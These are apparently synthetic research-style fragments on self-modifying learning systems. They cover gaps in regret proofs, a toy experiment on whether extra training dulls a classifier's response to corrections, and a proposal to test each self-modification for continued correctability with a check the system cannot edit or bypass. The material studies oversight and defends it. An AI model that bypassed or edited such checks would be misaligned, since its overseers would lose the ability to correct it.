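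A system that rewrites its own update rule is still a fixed function of its history, as long as its original program determines how it makes each change. Its regret is therefore well defined, and someone could in principle prove a bound that covers every change it might make. But the standard proofs don't cover such changes. The proof for Hedge, for instance, relies on the update rule being the same in every round.

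Wang and colleagues offer only slight experimental support, from a study they describe as a toy illustration. They trained a simple classifier, then continued training it to 2.4 times a set budget, which barely changed its accuracy (from 91.7% to 91.5%). They then gave both versions the same small set of corrections. On other examples of the same kind, the corrections raised accuracy by 0.50 percentage points in the version without the extra training and 0.44 points in the version with it. This difference is much smaller than the reported variation in the gains, which was 0.3 to 0.4 points. The classifier also did not modify itself.

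One proposal is to test each change a system makes to itself before accepting it. The test would apply a fixed set of corrections to the modified system and measure whether its behaviour still changes enough, including in cases the corrections didn't mention. The system must not be able to edit or bypass the test.
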